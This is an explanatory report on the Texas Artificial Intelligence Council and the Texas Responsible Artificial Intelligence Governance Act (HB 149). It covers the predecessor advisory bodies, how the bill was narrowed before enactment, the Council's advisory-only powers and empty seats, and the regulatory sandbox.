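# The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act

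## What is the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, and what came before it?

The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council is a seven-member state body created to study artificial intelligence (AI) in Texas and advise the legislature about it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) established the Council. The legislature passed the Act as House Bill 149 in the spring of 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Council can make recommendations but not binding rules. Appointments to it were still pending in late August 2026.

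Two other Texas bodies have names similar to the Council's. The Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council (the 2023 advisory council) examined the AI that state agencies used, and ceased to exist on January 1, 2025. The Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board (the public-sector advisory board) exists to help agencies with their AI, and has had members since November 2025. The 2023 advisory council's work passed mainly to the public-sector advisory board and the state's technology agency. The Council came out of a separate effort to regulate AI throughout the state.

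### Texas institutions and the Act's terms

The Texas Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, for up to 140 days beginning in January. Between sessions, its committees hold hearings and write interim reports with proposals for the next one. A study body that legislators set up in 2023 therefore had to finish by the end of 2024 for them to use its findings in the 2025 session. The next regular session begins in January 2027.

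Texas laws that create a new state board often let the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House each fill some of its seats, and the Act does so for the Council. Voters elect the lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, separately from the governor. House members choose the speaker from among themselves. The attorney general, who has nearly exclusive power to enforce the Act's bans, is also elected statewide, and the governor cannot dismiss the attorney general at will. The Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency, gives the Council administrative support.

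The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content, decisions or predictions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A developer is a person or company that develops an AI system made available in Texas by sale, lease, gift or any other means. A deployer is a person or company that deploys an AI system for use in Texas. If a California firm builds a tool for screening job applicants and a Dallas hospital uses it, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer.

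The Act prohibits a few uses of AI, most defined by the intent behind them, and requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when AI is involved. It also sets up a sandbox, a programme in which approved companies may test AI systems for a limited time with some state rules waived. The Act's other main part is the Council.

### The 2023 advisory council

By 2022, more than a third of Texas state agencies were using some form of AI, according to a DIR report cited by the science magazine Undark (2024). House Bill 2060 was an attempt to find out how they were using it. Representative Giovanni Capriglione and Senator Tan Parker, both Republicans, carried the bill, which passed the House 137 to 10 and the Senate 30 to 1. Abbott signed it on June 12, 2023. His stated purpose was to protect Texans' privacy and civil liberties while keeping the state attractive to technology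 companies (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Establishes New Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council*, 2023).

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2060* gave the body seven unpaid seats. The speaker appointed a House member and the lieutenant governor appointed a senator, and these two served as co-chairs. DIR's executive director, or a designee, held the third seat. The governor filled the other four with an academic in ethics, an academic in AI, an expert on the use of AI in law enforcement and an expert in constitutional and legal rights.

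Speaker Dade Phelan chose Capriglione and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick chose Parker, so the bill's two sponsors ended up running the body they had proposed. Amanda Crawford took the DIR seat, as the trade reporter DeShong noted in *Capriglione and Parker to Co-Chair AI Advisory Council*. On February 23, 2024, Abbott named the remaining four, whose backgrounds appear in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024):

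- John Bash, a lawyer in private practice and former United States Attorney for the Western District of Texas
- Mark Stone, chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System, with a doctorate in ethics
- Dean Teffer, a cybersecurity specialist with a doctorate in computer engineering
- Angela Wilkins, executive director of Rice University's Ken Kennedy Institute, which leads research on AI and computing

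The announcement did not list which seat each appointee would fill. Stone and Wilkins clearly suit the two academic seats, and Bash's record would suit either of the other two.

The members were to work mainly from a set of inventories. By July 1, 2024, every agency in the executive and legislative branches that spent state money had to list each "automated decision system" it was developing, using or buying. House Bill 2060 defined the term as an algorithm that uses data-based analytics to make or support governmental decisions, and it separated systems that decide without human intervention from those that inform a human decision-maker. A program that rejected a benefits claim with no official involved would fall in the first group, and one that ranked claims for a caseworker would fall in the second.

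For each system, the agency had to list the vendor, the kinds of data going in and coming out, the purpose, the security arrangements and the costs. It also had to report whether an independent third party had tested the system, whether the system had a known bias, or whether nobody had tested it for bias. Agencies had to describe reasonably foreseeable capabilities outside the intended use as well. The form was demanding for an agency that had only bought a chatbot, but it would have let a reader compare systems across all of state government.

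After receiving the inventories, the 2023 advisory council had to consider how the systems affected residents' legal rights and what liabilities the state might incur. It also had to judge whether state government needed a code of ethics for AI and recommend steps that agencies could take without new legislation. It could not order agencies to do anything.

House Bill 2060 called for appointments by October 1, 2023, and a first meeting by November 1. Abbott made his appointments almost five months late, and the first substantive meeting was on March 21, 2024. The final report was due on December 1, so the members had a little over eight months for work that the legislature had expected to take thirteen.

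That first meeting lasted three hours. DIR, the Department of Transportation, the Workforce Commission and the Teacher Retirement System described what they were doing with AI. According to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers and agency leaders experiment, ponder policies for an AI future* (2024), DIR lawyer Jennie Hoelscher told members that some agencies had very restrictive rules on AI while others were very open to employees using generative tools such as ChatGPT. The Department of Transportation was testing or using AI to detect crashes, process invoices and analyse video from traffic cameras.

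Speaking at a think tank's policy summit later that day, Capriglione said one agency had cut its invoice processing from two or three weeks to 13 seconds. He was relaying the agency's own claim, but it helps explain the mood. Parker counted at least seven or eight ideas for bills from a single morning, and Capriglione counted ten or a dozen. The possibilities included naming an agency to write state AI policy or creating a separate office to do it.

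More meetings followed in May and June. By then, witnesses had come from the state's education, health, child protection, prison, police and insurance agencies, as DeShong reported in *State Agencies Due to Submit AI Inventories*. People can lose a benefit or a licence because of these agencies' decisions, so the hearings covered much more than back-office software.

The final report had to summarise the inventories, assess how government AI affected residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy, and recommend policies against unfair discrimination. The co-chairs had made plain from the start that it would probably also propose a code of ethics for state government. After the March meeting, Parker's office described the code as a primary focus of the advisory council's mandate in the Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024).

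The Texas Senate Committee on Business and Commerce published its *Interim Report to the 89th Legislature* (2024) on December 20, the same month as the 2023 advisory council's deadline. Its recommendations are easily mistaken for the council's. Patrick had asked the committee to monitor the council's findings as part of a wider study of AI. The committee recommended a code of conduct for agencies, DIR standards for certifying state contractors' AI systems, and a report from each agency every two years on the AI it used.

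The committee also made proposals that went well beyond state government. It proposed bias audits, with public results, for AI in health care, finance, employment and insurance, and it wanted people to be able to appeal AI-driven decisions and have a human review them. The Act includes neither proposal, but it does define the roles of developers and deployers, as the committee had urged.

House Bill 2060 abolished the 2023 advisory council on January 1, 2025, about two weeks before the new legislative session opened. The council could therefore not lobby for its own proposals, but its co-chairs still had their seats in the legislature. House Bill 3808, introduced in that session, would have re-created the council with a new report due on December 1, 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025). The 54 new state entities created in the session do not include such a council.

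### Where its work went

Parker took up the unfinished work in Senate Bill 1964. He filed it in March 2025, and his office's *Senator Tan Parker Introduces Legislation* (2025) listed a code of ethics, minimum standards for managing risk and a new advisory board among the bill's main provisions. The bill passed and took effect on September 1, 2025. In *Texas governor names AI advisory board members*, StateScoop, a news outlet that covers state technology, calls the law an outgrowth of the 2023 advisory council.

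The text of Senate Bill 1964 supports that description. House Bill 2060 had told the council to judge whether state government needed a code of ethics. Senate Bill 1964 requires DIR to write the code and state agencies and local governments to adopt it, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). It also makes the inventories, a single exercise in 2024, part of the information that DIR regularly collects from agencies, according to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*. The legislature put the new provisions in Subchapter S of Chapter 2054 of the Government Code, where the 2023 advisory council's provisions had been until they expired.

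DIR has since proposed a code under this law with seven principles, according to *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use* in the trade publication Industry Insider. The code would require agencies to document their compliance, offer people a means of redress and train staff to check what AI systems produce. DIR's board adopted the code and the minimum standards in February 2026. By its meeting on May 21, the agency had certified 57 AI training programmes out of 87 applications, according to Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*.

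Capriglione, who sponsored the 2023 advisory council, also wrote the Act, which took shape over the same period. He chaired the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, which published its *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) in May 2024, while the advisory council was still holding hearings. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of House Bill 149 cites that committee as the bill's background. The Act has its own inventory provision, which requires agencies to include their AI systems in the technology reviews they already carry out, but it mainly addresses the conduct of anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas.

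The 2023 advisory council could look only at systems that state agencies developed, used or bought. The Council covers AI across the state, including whether existing laws hold back innovation and whether large technology companies have undue influence over regulation. The law on the Council is in the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 554. Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, part of the Business and Commerce Code. The Council's work still overlaps somewhat with the advisory council's, since two of its eleven statutory purposes concern using AI to make state government more efficient, and it must also train state agencies and local governments.

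This overlap probably helps explain why some summaries of Texas law mistakenly attribute the public-sector advisory board to the Act. The Texas Legislative Council, a nonpartisan agency that serves the legislature and has no connection with the AI bodies, publishes a list of new state entities after each session. Its *New, Renamed, and Abolished State Governmental Entities* (2025) gives Section 5 of Senate Bill 1964 as the legal basis for the public-sector advisory board and Section 4 of House Bill 149 as the basis for the Artificial Intelligence Council. Both bodies depend on DIR for administrative support, and each law has its own sandbox, which can add to the confusion.

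The public-sector advisory board shares information on AI among agencies, consults with DIR and looks for ways to use AI to cut paperwork and speed up purchasing. It may also recommend removing rules that restrict AI innovation. The governor or a designee picks all eight members. Six represent state agencies, and two are members of the public with expertise in technology.

Abbott appointed eight people to the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board on November 6, 2025, just over nine weeks after Senate Bill 1964 took effect, for terms that run to September 1, 2027. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025), four are chief information officers, at the Workforce Commission, the Health and Human Services Commission, the Department of Transportation and the attorney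 general's office. The other two agency members are the chief financial officer of the Department of Criminal Justice and the head of the Office of Public Insurance Counsel. The remaining two appointees work for the technology companies CGI and Snowflake. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker share appointments to the Council, which were still pending nearly eight months after the Act took effect.

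## How was the Act narrowed before it passed?

Capriglione's proposal went through seven versions between October 28, 2024 and May 30, 2025. The early versions would have required most sizeable companies that use AI for important decisions to check it for discrimination. The Act instead mostly bans deliberate abuses. Capriglione made the largest cut on March 14, 2025, when he gave up his first bill, HB 1709, and filed House Bill 149 (HB 149). A few provisions had already been dropped by then, and the House or the Senate removed others later.

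### The October draft and HB 1709

Capriglione said that more than 300 industry experts and others had contributed to his 41-page draft, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*. He also sat on the steering committee of a multistate group of lawmakers working on similar laws. The group's founder, Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, had failed to pass a bill there, but Colorado enacted a version of that bill in 2024. In a presentation that year, Capriglione argued that "AI threats are too serious to piecemeal a solution."

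Capriglione's draft covered any AI system that was a "contributing factor" in an important decision about a consumer, even one factor among many. The bill he filed as HB 1709 on December 23 covered only systems that were a "substantial factor". Although the filed bill raised the fines, it cut companies' impact assessments from two a year to one. It also dropped both a requirement that trained staff oversee high-risk systems and a ban on inferring people's emotions without their consent.

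The draft, which was never filed, also let affected consumers sue companies that broke its bans. They could seek a declaration or an injunction and recover legal costs, but not damages. The law firm Covington correctly described this as a limited private right of action. This right did not extend to the duties on high-risk systems, and HB 1709 left it out, as Meyer noted in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (2025). HB 149 as filed contained nothing on private suits, and in April a House committee added an express bar on them.

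Other commentary also conflicts with the bill's texts. Covington wrote that the October draft imposed no reporting requirements on developers, but that draft would have required a developer who learned of a discrimination risk to investigate it and inform the attorney general. The lawyer Oliver Roberts, writing in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), listed emotion recognition among the uses that HB 1709 would ban, but only the October draft contained that ban.

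### How HB 1709 would have worked

HB 1709 relied on two definitions. A consequential decision was one that had a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, housing, work, credit, insurance, health care or several other things the bill listed. A high-risk system was any AI system that was a substantial factor in such a decision.

Capriglione defined a substantial factor as one that the decision-maker considered, that was likely to alter the outcome, and that weighed more heavily than any other factor. A bank's credit model would not have qualified if the loan officer gave more weight to income than to the model's score. The exemptions for a long list of technologies, from spreadsheets to spam filters, had no practical effect. Each technology lost its exemption if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and until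 then it was not high-risk anyway.

HB 1709 would have required companies that developed, distributed or deployed a high-risk system to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The bill defined this to include only discrimination that state or federal law already forbade. It added steps for preventing such discrimination, and a company that followed them would have been presumed to have used reasonable care.

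Before supplying a system, the developer had to give the deployer a written report on its proper uses, known limitations, performance, training data and risks of discrimination. Both had to adopt a risk management policy. The deployer had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any deliberate change that increased the risk of discrimination. The attorney general could demand to see the assessment, which covered the system's purpose, data, performance and monitoring, along with any discrimination risk that the deployer knew of or could reasonably foresee.

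HB 1709 required a company whose high-risk system interacted with consumers to tell them that the system was AI, what decision it might affect, which factors it used and what part humans played. A consumer could appeal a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and could ask for an explanation. The bill set no deadline or procedure for the appeal.

Small businesses, as the US Small Business Administration defines them, were exempt from all of these duties and from the bans. HB 1709 listed employment among the consequential decisions, but its definition of a consumer left out anyone acting in an employment context, so a job applicant might have had no protection. Meyer nevertheless expected recruitment to be one of the areas most affected. The October draft had avoided the problem by counting every Texas resident as a consumer.

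### What HB 149 kept, and what the two chambers changed

HB 149, Capriglione's second version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, dropped the category of high-risk systems and the duties attached to them. The table shows where each major provision was dropped.

| Provision | Last text with it | First text without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' right to sue over banned uses | October draft | HB 1709 |
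| Ban on emotion recognition without consent | October draft | HB 1709 |
| Reasonable care, developers' reports and impact assessments | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed |
| Companies' duty to tell consumers about high-risk AI | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed |
| Small-business exemption | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed |
| Right to know whether AI systems use one's personal data | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed |
| Grants for AI workforce training | HB 1709 | HB 149 as filed |
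| Right to appeal an AI decision and get an explanation | HB 149 as filed | House committee version |
| Ban on political-viewpoint discrimination | House committee version | Version the House passed |

The bans also changed. In HB 1709, they often depended on what a system could do or what effect it had. For example, the bill prohibited developing any system capable of producing unlawful sexual deepfakes. HB 149 applied that ban only to systems built with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing such material. Capriglione also made the bans on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or traits) and biometric identification apply only to government, and added a ban on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully.

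The advocacy group TCAI wrote in *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) that HB 149's key elements were largely limited to government systems. That is true of the disclosure duty and some of the bans, but the bans on intentional discrimination, incitement to harm and certain sexual content also apply to private companies. Because HB 149 dropped the small-business exemption, these bans cover small firms that HB 1709 would have exempted.

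The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency unanimously approved its own version, according to TCJL's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*. Capriglione and Bhojani's committee version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* removed the right of appeal. In March, Capriglione had kept that right and extended it from high-risk systems to any AI system.

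The ban on political-viewpoint discrimination was dropped next. It was new in HB 149 and would have stopped online services from using AI to block or demote users for their political speech. In the House version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Capriglione, Button and colleagues replaced it with a ban on AI intended solely to infringe constitutional rights. They also added a ban on chatbots that imitate children in sexual conversations. The House passed this version 146 to 3 on April 23.

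The Senate committee's version widened the bill in one respect. Until then, only government agencies had to tell people they were dealing with AI. Capriglione and Campbell's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) also required health care providers to tell patients when they used AI in treatment. It treated federally insured banks as complying with the discrimination ban if they followed banking law.

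Senator Charles Schwertner, who carried the bill in the Senate, then amended it on the floor on May 23. According to TCAI's *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act* (2025), his changes exempted hospital districts and public universities from the bill's requirements. The enacted exemption is narrower, because it only excludes them from the definition of a "governmental entity". They are therefore exempt from the bans on social scoring and biometric identification, but not from the bans that cover any "person". Another late addition excuses state agencies from new duties in any year when the legislature gives them no money for the purpose. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 on May 23, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17 on May 30.

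The enacted text still contains a presumption from HB 1709 that a person "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing in the chapter now requires reasonable care.

### A landlord under both texts

Suppose a landlord with thousands of apartments buys a tool that scores applicants from their credit and eviction records, and rejects everyone below a cut-off. Applicants from one racial group fail far more often. Neither the landlord nor the vendor intended this, but it is still a disparate impact, which means a worse outcome for a protected group.

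Under HB 1709, the tool would have been a high-risk system because it largely decided who got housing. The vendor would have had to tell the landlord about its known discrimination risks, and the landlord would have had to check for such risks every year. These duties would have applied even if no discrimination had occurred.

Whether the pattern was algorithmic discrimination would have depended on existing law. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that the federal Fair Housing Act allows claims based on disparate impact, so a landlord who could not justify the cut-off might well have been in breach. If the landlord found that the tool had discriminated, they would have had to stop using it until it complied, and notify the authorities and the rejected applicants. An applicant could also have asked for an explanation and tried to appeal by arguing that the rejection harmed their health, safety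 or fundamental rights.

The landlord has not violated the Act, which forbids deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact is not enough on its own to prove that intent, but the gap in rejections could support a case alongside other evidence, such as emails showing that the landlord kept the tool because of the gap. However, the Act does not require the landlord to look for the gap, and it gives the applicant no right to learn that AI was involved. The applicant could still sue under the Fair Housing Act, but would probably start with less evidence.

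Under HB 149, disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Pluribus News reported the term as "disparate treatment," which usually means treating people differently on purpose. The Act's discrimination ban does not cover inadvertent bias, although the sponsors' statement of intent, which the Senate Research Center reprinted in May, cited testimony that unchecked AI may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias.

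### The powers the Council lost

The October draft gave the Council eight members, and HB 1709 raised the number to ten by adding a senator and a House member as non-voting members. The governor would have appointed four of the other eight and chosen the chair, and the Council would have been housed in the governor's office. HB 1709 let the Council adopt rules, including standards for ethical AI development and guidelines for judging whether systems were safe and fair. It is unclear how far these could have bound private companies, because the Council could adopt only rules necessary to administer its own duties. State agencies could request written advisory opinions from the Council. Companies would have submitted their sandbox applications to the Council, which was to run the programme jointly with DIR.

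The Council would also have received some notices of discrimination. A deployer whose system had discriminated would have had to notify the affected consumers, and also the Council, the attorney general or the agency that regulated its industry. On a plain reading, it could have complied without telling the Council. Notice to the Council would have been compulsory when a system broke one of the bans, and when a company fixed a violation to avoid being sued.

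Most of this was removed in March. Capriglione moved the Council to the Department of Information Resources (DIR), barred it from making rules or issuing binding guidance, and replaced its advisory opinions with reports to the legislature. The notices of discrimination were removed along with the high-risk duties. In April the House committee made DIR responsible for the sandbox applications.

The final narrowing took place in the Senate committee in May. Capriglione and Campbell cut the Council to seven members by removing both legislators and one of the governor's appointees, and ended the notices about fixed violations. They also deleted the word "investigate" from two of the Council's purposes, leaving it to "evaluate" the influence of technology companies. The statement of intent still described the Council as overseeing compliance, though by then it could do so only by writing reports.

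### Why the bill shrank

Capriglione wanted a law that other Republican states would copy. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* quotes his phrase for it, "a red state model". But much of the opposition to HB 1709 came from business and free-market groups. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Alphabet and Microsoft, told Meyer that antidiscrimination laws already applied to AI and that the bill would add "a third layer of regulation". Omaar was right that HB 1709 relied on existing definitions of discrimination. But its reports and assessments would have been new work for companies, and advance checks can catch problems that lawsuits address only after the harm is done.

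Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote that developers and deployers would be constantly updating compliance documents because companies modify leading language models almost monthly. This was an overstatement, since HB 1709 required a new assessment only after a change that increased the risk of discrimination. But companies would still have had to spend time judging whether each update did so.

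Roberts called the core definitions in HB 1709 vague and circular. They were vague, since few companies could say exactly how much weight a manager gives to a score. But the bill defined a consequential decision without referring to substantial factors, so the definitions were not circular.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the same definition was too narrow. Scherer told Meyer that companies could escape the law "by simply assigning a human to rubber-stamp algorithmic 'recommendations'", and wanted the October draft's "contributing factor" back. Under the definition's wording, a score that a manager always accepts would still outweigh everything else, but an investigator would have to prove that the manager exercised no judgment. Scherer raised this in January, and HB 149 then removed the duties that the definition was meant to trigger.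 Another cut was in line with Scherer's views, since Scherer had warned that the ban on systems capable of making sexual deepfakes threatened free speech.

The evidence that industry pressure caused the rewrite is good but mostly second-hand. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported that industry pushback led Capriglione to abandon HB 1709. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a free-market group, thanked him in testimony for removing "onerous and problematic provisions" that it and others had flagged.

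Capriglione's explanations were more general. Before refiling, he defended the project by telling Pluribus News that there were "valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability" over AI. When the House passed HB 149, he told NY1 (2025) that it had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. He later said that restricting government was "actually easier to get done because it's a public process", according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. That helps explain why limits on government survived, but not how much the critics influenced him.

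Americans for Prosperity also pointed to Virginia, where Governor Glenn Youngkin had vetoed a bill similar to HB 1709. The veto came on March 24, ten days after Capriglione filed HB 149, so it cannot have caused the rewrite, though it may have discouraged anyone from restoring the old duties. Capriglione could plausibly have feared a veto in Texas, but this is a guess.

The narrower bill won over some conservatives. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* praised its regulatory certainty, its sandbox and its protection against expensive lawsuits. Texas Policy Research, another free-market group, still recommended a vote against HB 149 unless legislators amended it substantially. Its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* recounts the group's warnings about a larger regulatory state and significant costs to taxpayers.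 House votes against the bill rose from 3 in April to 17 in May, but the certified totals do not show why.

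## Who sits on the Council, what may it do, and what is its part in the sandbox?

The Council has seven seats but no publicly known members. *Texas Artificial Intelligence Council*, Chapter 554 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, sets its structure, powers and limits. The Council also has a small part in the sandbox for companies, which DIR runs.

### Seats, terms and staff

The governor appoints three members, the lieutenant governor two and the speaker two, all from the public. They serve four-year terms, staggered so that three or four expire every two years. Some of the first members will therefore need shorter terms, but Chapter 554 has no rule for choosing which ones. The governor picks the chair from all seven members, and the members elect a vice chair. The lieutenant governor and the speaker could fill a majority of the seats before the governor acts, but the Council would then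 have no chair.

Every member must live in Texas and know about at least one of seven fields: AI, the management of its risks, privacy and data security, policy and regulation, the ethics of technology or law, government efficiency, or fair competition. The Council could therefore have no AI specialist. The 2023 advisory council, by contrast, had one seat for an academic in AI and another for an academic in ethics. Chapter 554 does not exclude people who work for technology companies, although the Council has to evaluate those companies' influence. The state's general ethics laws may restrict such members.

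The Council may hire an executive director and other staff, and it may set up an advisory board of outside experts. It must sign a memorandum of understanding with DIR that covers the administrative support the Council needs and how DIR will recover its expenses.

It is unclear where the Council would get the money to pay DIR back. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), the official estimate of the bill's cost, assumed that existing resources could cover the Council's administrative costs. DIR had said it needed eight new employees to carry out the Act, including two systems analysts, two programmers and a technical writer, but the note does not describe any of them as Council staff.

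### What the Council must do and what it may do

Chapter 554 gives the Council eleven purposes, three of which concern ethics and safety. The Council is to ensure that AI systems in Texas are ethical, ensure that they do not harm public safety or individual freedoms, and advise the legislature on their ethical and legal use. Its safety work includes recommendations on the Penal Code and the state's product liability law. For example, it might propose a new crime or a clearer rule on when a software maker must pay for injuries.

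The Council must also look for laws that impede AI innovation and recommend reforms. This duty could conflict with its safety work. Two more of its purposes concern using AI to make state government more efficient.

Another two concern the power of technology companies. The Council is to evaluate possible regulatory capture, which normally means that an industry uses regulation to its own advantage, and to find out whether companies use AI tools designed to censor competitors or users. The wording on capture is muddled because it refers to burdens on smaller innovators "caused by the use of artificial intelligence systems", while critics of capture usually worry about burdens caused by regulation.

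The Council's last three purposes are to publish a study of how the law currently regulates AI, receive DIR's reports on the sandbox, and recommend improvements to the sandbox. The study is the only specific document the Council has to produce, and Chapter 554 sets no deadline for it.

The Council's clearest duty is in a separate section, under which it "shall conduct training programs" on AI for state agencies and local governments. The Council is not required to issue reports, but it may report to the legislature on the use of AI in Texas. It may also report on whether AI systems comply with state law, the ethics of deploying them, data privacy and security, and legal liability.

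DIR is already doing much of the training. Another state law requires certain state and local employees to complete a certified AI course every year, and DIR certifies the courses in consultation with the public-sector advisory board. It had approved more than 100 by late August 2026, according to Government Technology's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. DIR's own free course, released in April, had more than 60,000 views on YouTube. Training by the Council would repeat these courses unless it covered something they do not.

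DIR has also done some of the groundwork for advice on efficiency. In early 2026 it asked every state agency which of its business applications used AI and what it was doing to limit the risks. All of them responded, according to Industry Insider, and DIR expected to finish its report in the autumn. The Council could use those findings instead of running its own survey.

### Can an advisory body "ensure" anything?

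Section 554.103 prevents the Council from acting as a regulator, even though the Council has a duty to "ensure" that AI is ethical, a term the Act does not define. It may not adopt rules, issue binding guidance, interfere with or override a state agency, or use any power that Chapter 554 does not grant.

In practice, the Council can pursue ethical AI only through research, training and persuasion. Another section of Capriglione's Act calls for a broad reading of its AI provisions to protect people from foreseeable risks. Courts probably wouldn't use that section to expand the Council's powers, because they usually give a specific limit more weight than a general instruction.

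The Council also has no power to demand documents or testimony. Members who suspected a search company of using AI to hide a competitor's products, for example, could invite the company to explain itself, hear from the competitor and read outside research. If the company refused to cooperate, they could publish their suspicions but might never find out whether they were right.

A body that only advises still has advantages. It imposes no compliance costs on companies, can study problems that involve several agencies, and leaves decisions to elected legislators. A mistaken recommendation is also easier to withdraw than a mistaken rule, which matters when the technology changes quickly. The statement of intent that the Senate Research Center reprinted includes supporting innovation among the Council's aims, and a council without binding powers is unlikely to hinder it.

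The 2023 advisory council's link to the state's AI code of ethics suggests that advice has influenced Texas law before. But Parker, who co-chaired that council, could sponsor the necessary law himself. The Council will have no legislators, so its members will have to persuade one to introduce their proposals, and the legislature does not have to respond.

Some critics thought that the state was already taking on too much. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* criticized many of that session's AI proposals for their cost, their expansion of state power and their "vague mandates." The complaint about vagueness fits the Council well, but the other two do not, because the Council has no authority over anyone and the Legislative Budget Board expected it to need no new money. Most of the $24.9 million that the board estimated the Act would cost in its first two years was for the attorney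 general's office.

### Empty seats and uncertain money

Tony Sauerhoff, DIR's executive director, told the agency's board in late August 2026 that appointments to the Council were still pending, as Government Technology reported. No appointments appear to have been announced since.

The Act sets no deadline for the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker to choose the Council's members, so they have not missed one. The Texas Legislative Council's list shows that the legislature gave other new bodies much stricter timetables. The Texas Commission on Marriage and Family, created in the same session, also has seven members, chosen by the same three officials in the same proportions. But that commission had to report by November 1, 2026, and it will cease to exist on December 31. The list gives no expiry date for the Artificial Intelligence Council.

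Because of the delay, the Council has already lost most of its chance to influence the session that begins in January 2027. If the Council finished its study after that session ended, legislators would normally have to wait until 2029 to act on it.

Lack of money may be another obstacle. Under section 9 of the Act, a state agency must carry out a duty the Act imposes only in fiscal years for which the legislature has specifically funded that duty. In other years, the agency may use other funds to do so. If it does not carry out the duty, it must say so in its next budget request and estimate the cost.

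Section 9 could excuse DIR from supporting the Council or creating the sandbox. It could also excuse the Council from its training duty if the Council counts as a state agency, which the Act does not make clear. Section 9 is a poor explanation for the empty seats, because choosing seven people costs almost nothing.

HB 149 appropriated no money, and it is unclear whether the state budget for 2026 and 2027 funded DIR's duties under the bill. DIR has done at least some of the work, publishing a standard notice that agencies can use to tell people they are dealing with AI. Sauerhoff said the notice meets the requirements of both the Act and Senate Bill 1964.

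DIR's request for the next two-year budget, which begins in September 2027, includes about $7.1 million for AI. The money would pay for AI governance and training, help for agencies, the sandbox programmes and staff support for the advisory bodies, according to Government Technology's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*. If DIR had skipped any of its duties under the Act for lack of money, it would have had to say so in this request. The article mentions no such statement, but that is only weak evidence that there was none, since the article covers the agency's whole budget.

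The request is also smaller than DIR's earlier estimate. In 2025 the agency said the Act alone would require about $1.07 million a year for salaries and $3 million for technology. It is now requesting about $3.6 million a year for all of its AI work. DIR had put the cost of each AI system in the sandbox at between $50,000 and $400,000, so the smaller request may mean that it expects few companies to take part. It may also plan to rely on existing staff. State budget instructions had told agencies to start by cutting their basic requests by 3 percent, which would have discouraged a larger figure.

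### How a company would use the sandbox

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), Chapter 553 of the same code, sets the rules for the sandbox. Companies in the programme do not need the licences that state law would normally require for what they are testing.

Suppose a company builds a system that examines photographs of a house and writes an inspection report for the buyer. Texas licenses home inspectors, and the company does not have a licence. It would first apply to DIR, which must set the application form by rule. The company would have to describe the system and its intended use, and assess its potential effects on consumers, privacy and public safety. It would also need a plan for dealing with any harm during the test, and proof that it complied with any applicable federal AI laws.

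The company would then need approval from DIR and from any state agency that DIR decided would normally regulate it. In this case that would probably be the Texas Real Estate Commission, which licenses inspectors. The Council has no vote on applications.

During the test, the attorney general could not charge the company for breaking a rule the state had waived, and state agencies could not fine it or suspend its licences for doing so. Chapter 553 does not list the rules the state may waive or specify how to choose them. DIR and the other agency would presumably decide which rules to waive when they approved the test.

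The protection has important limits:

- The state cannot waive the Act's bans or its disclosure requirements. The company could not use its test to discriminate unlawfully on purpose, for example.
- The company would still have to obey federal law.
- Chapter 553 does not block private lawsuits. A buyer whose report missed a cracked foundation could still sue if other law allowed it.

A test can last up to 36 months. DIR may extend it for good cause, and Chapter 553 puts no limit on the length of the extension.

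Every three months the company would have to report to DIR on how well the system was performing, how it was reducing risks and what consumers and others affected thought of it. DIR must protect the company's trade secrets and other sensitive information. Once a year, DIR must tell the legislature how many participants are testing systems and how the systems are performing overall, and recommend any changes to the law.

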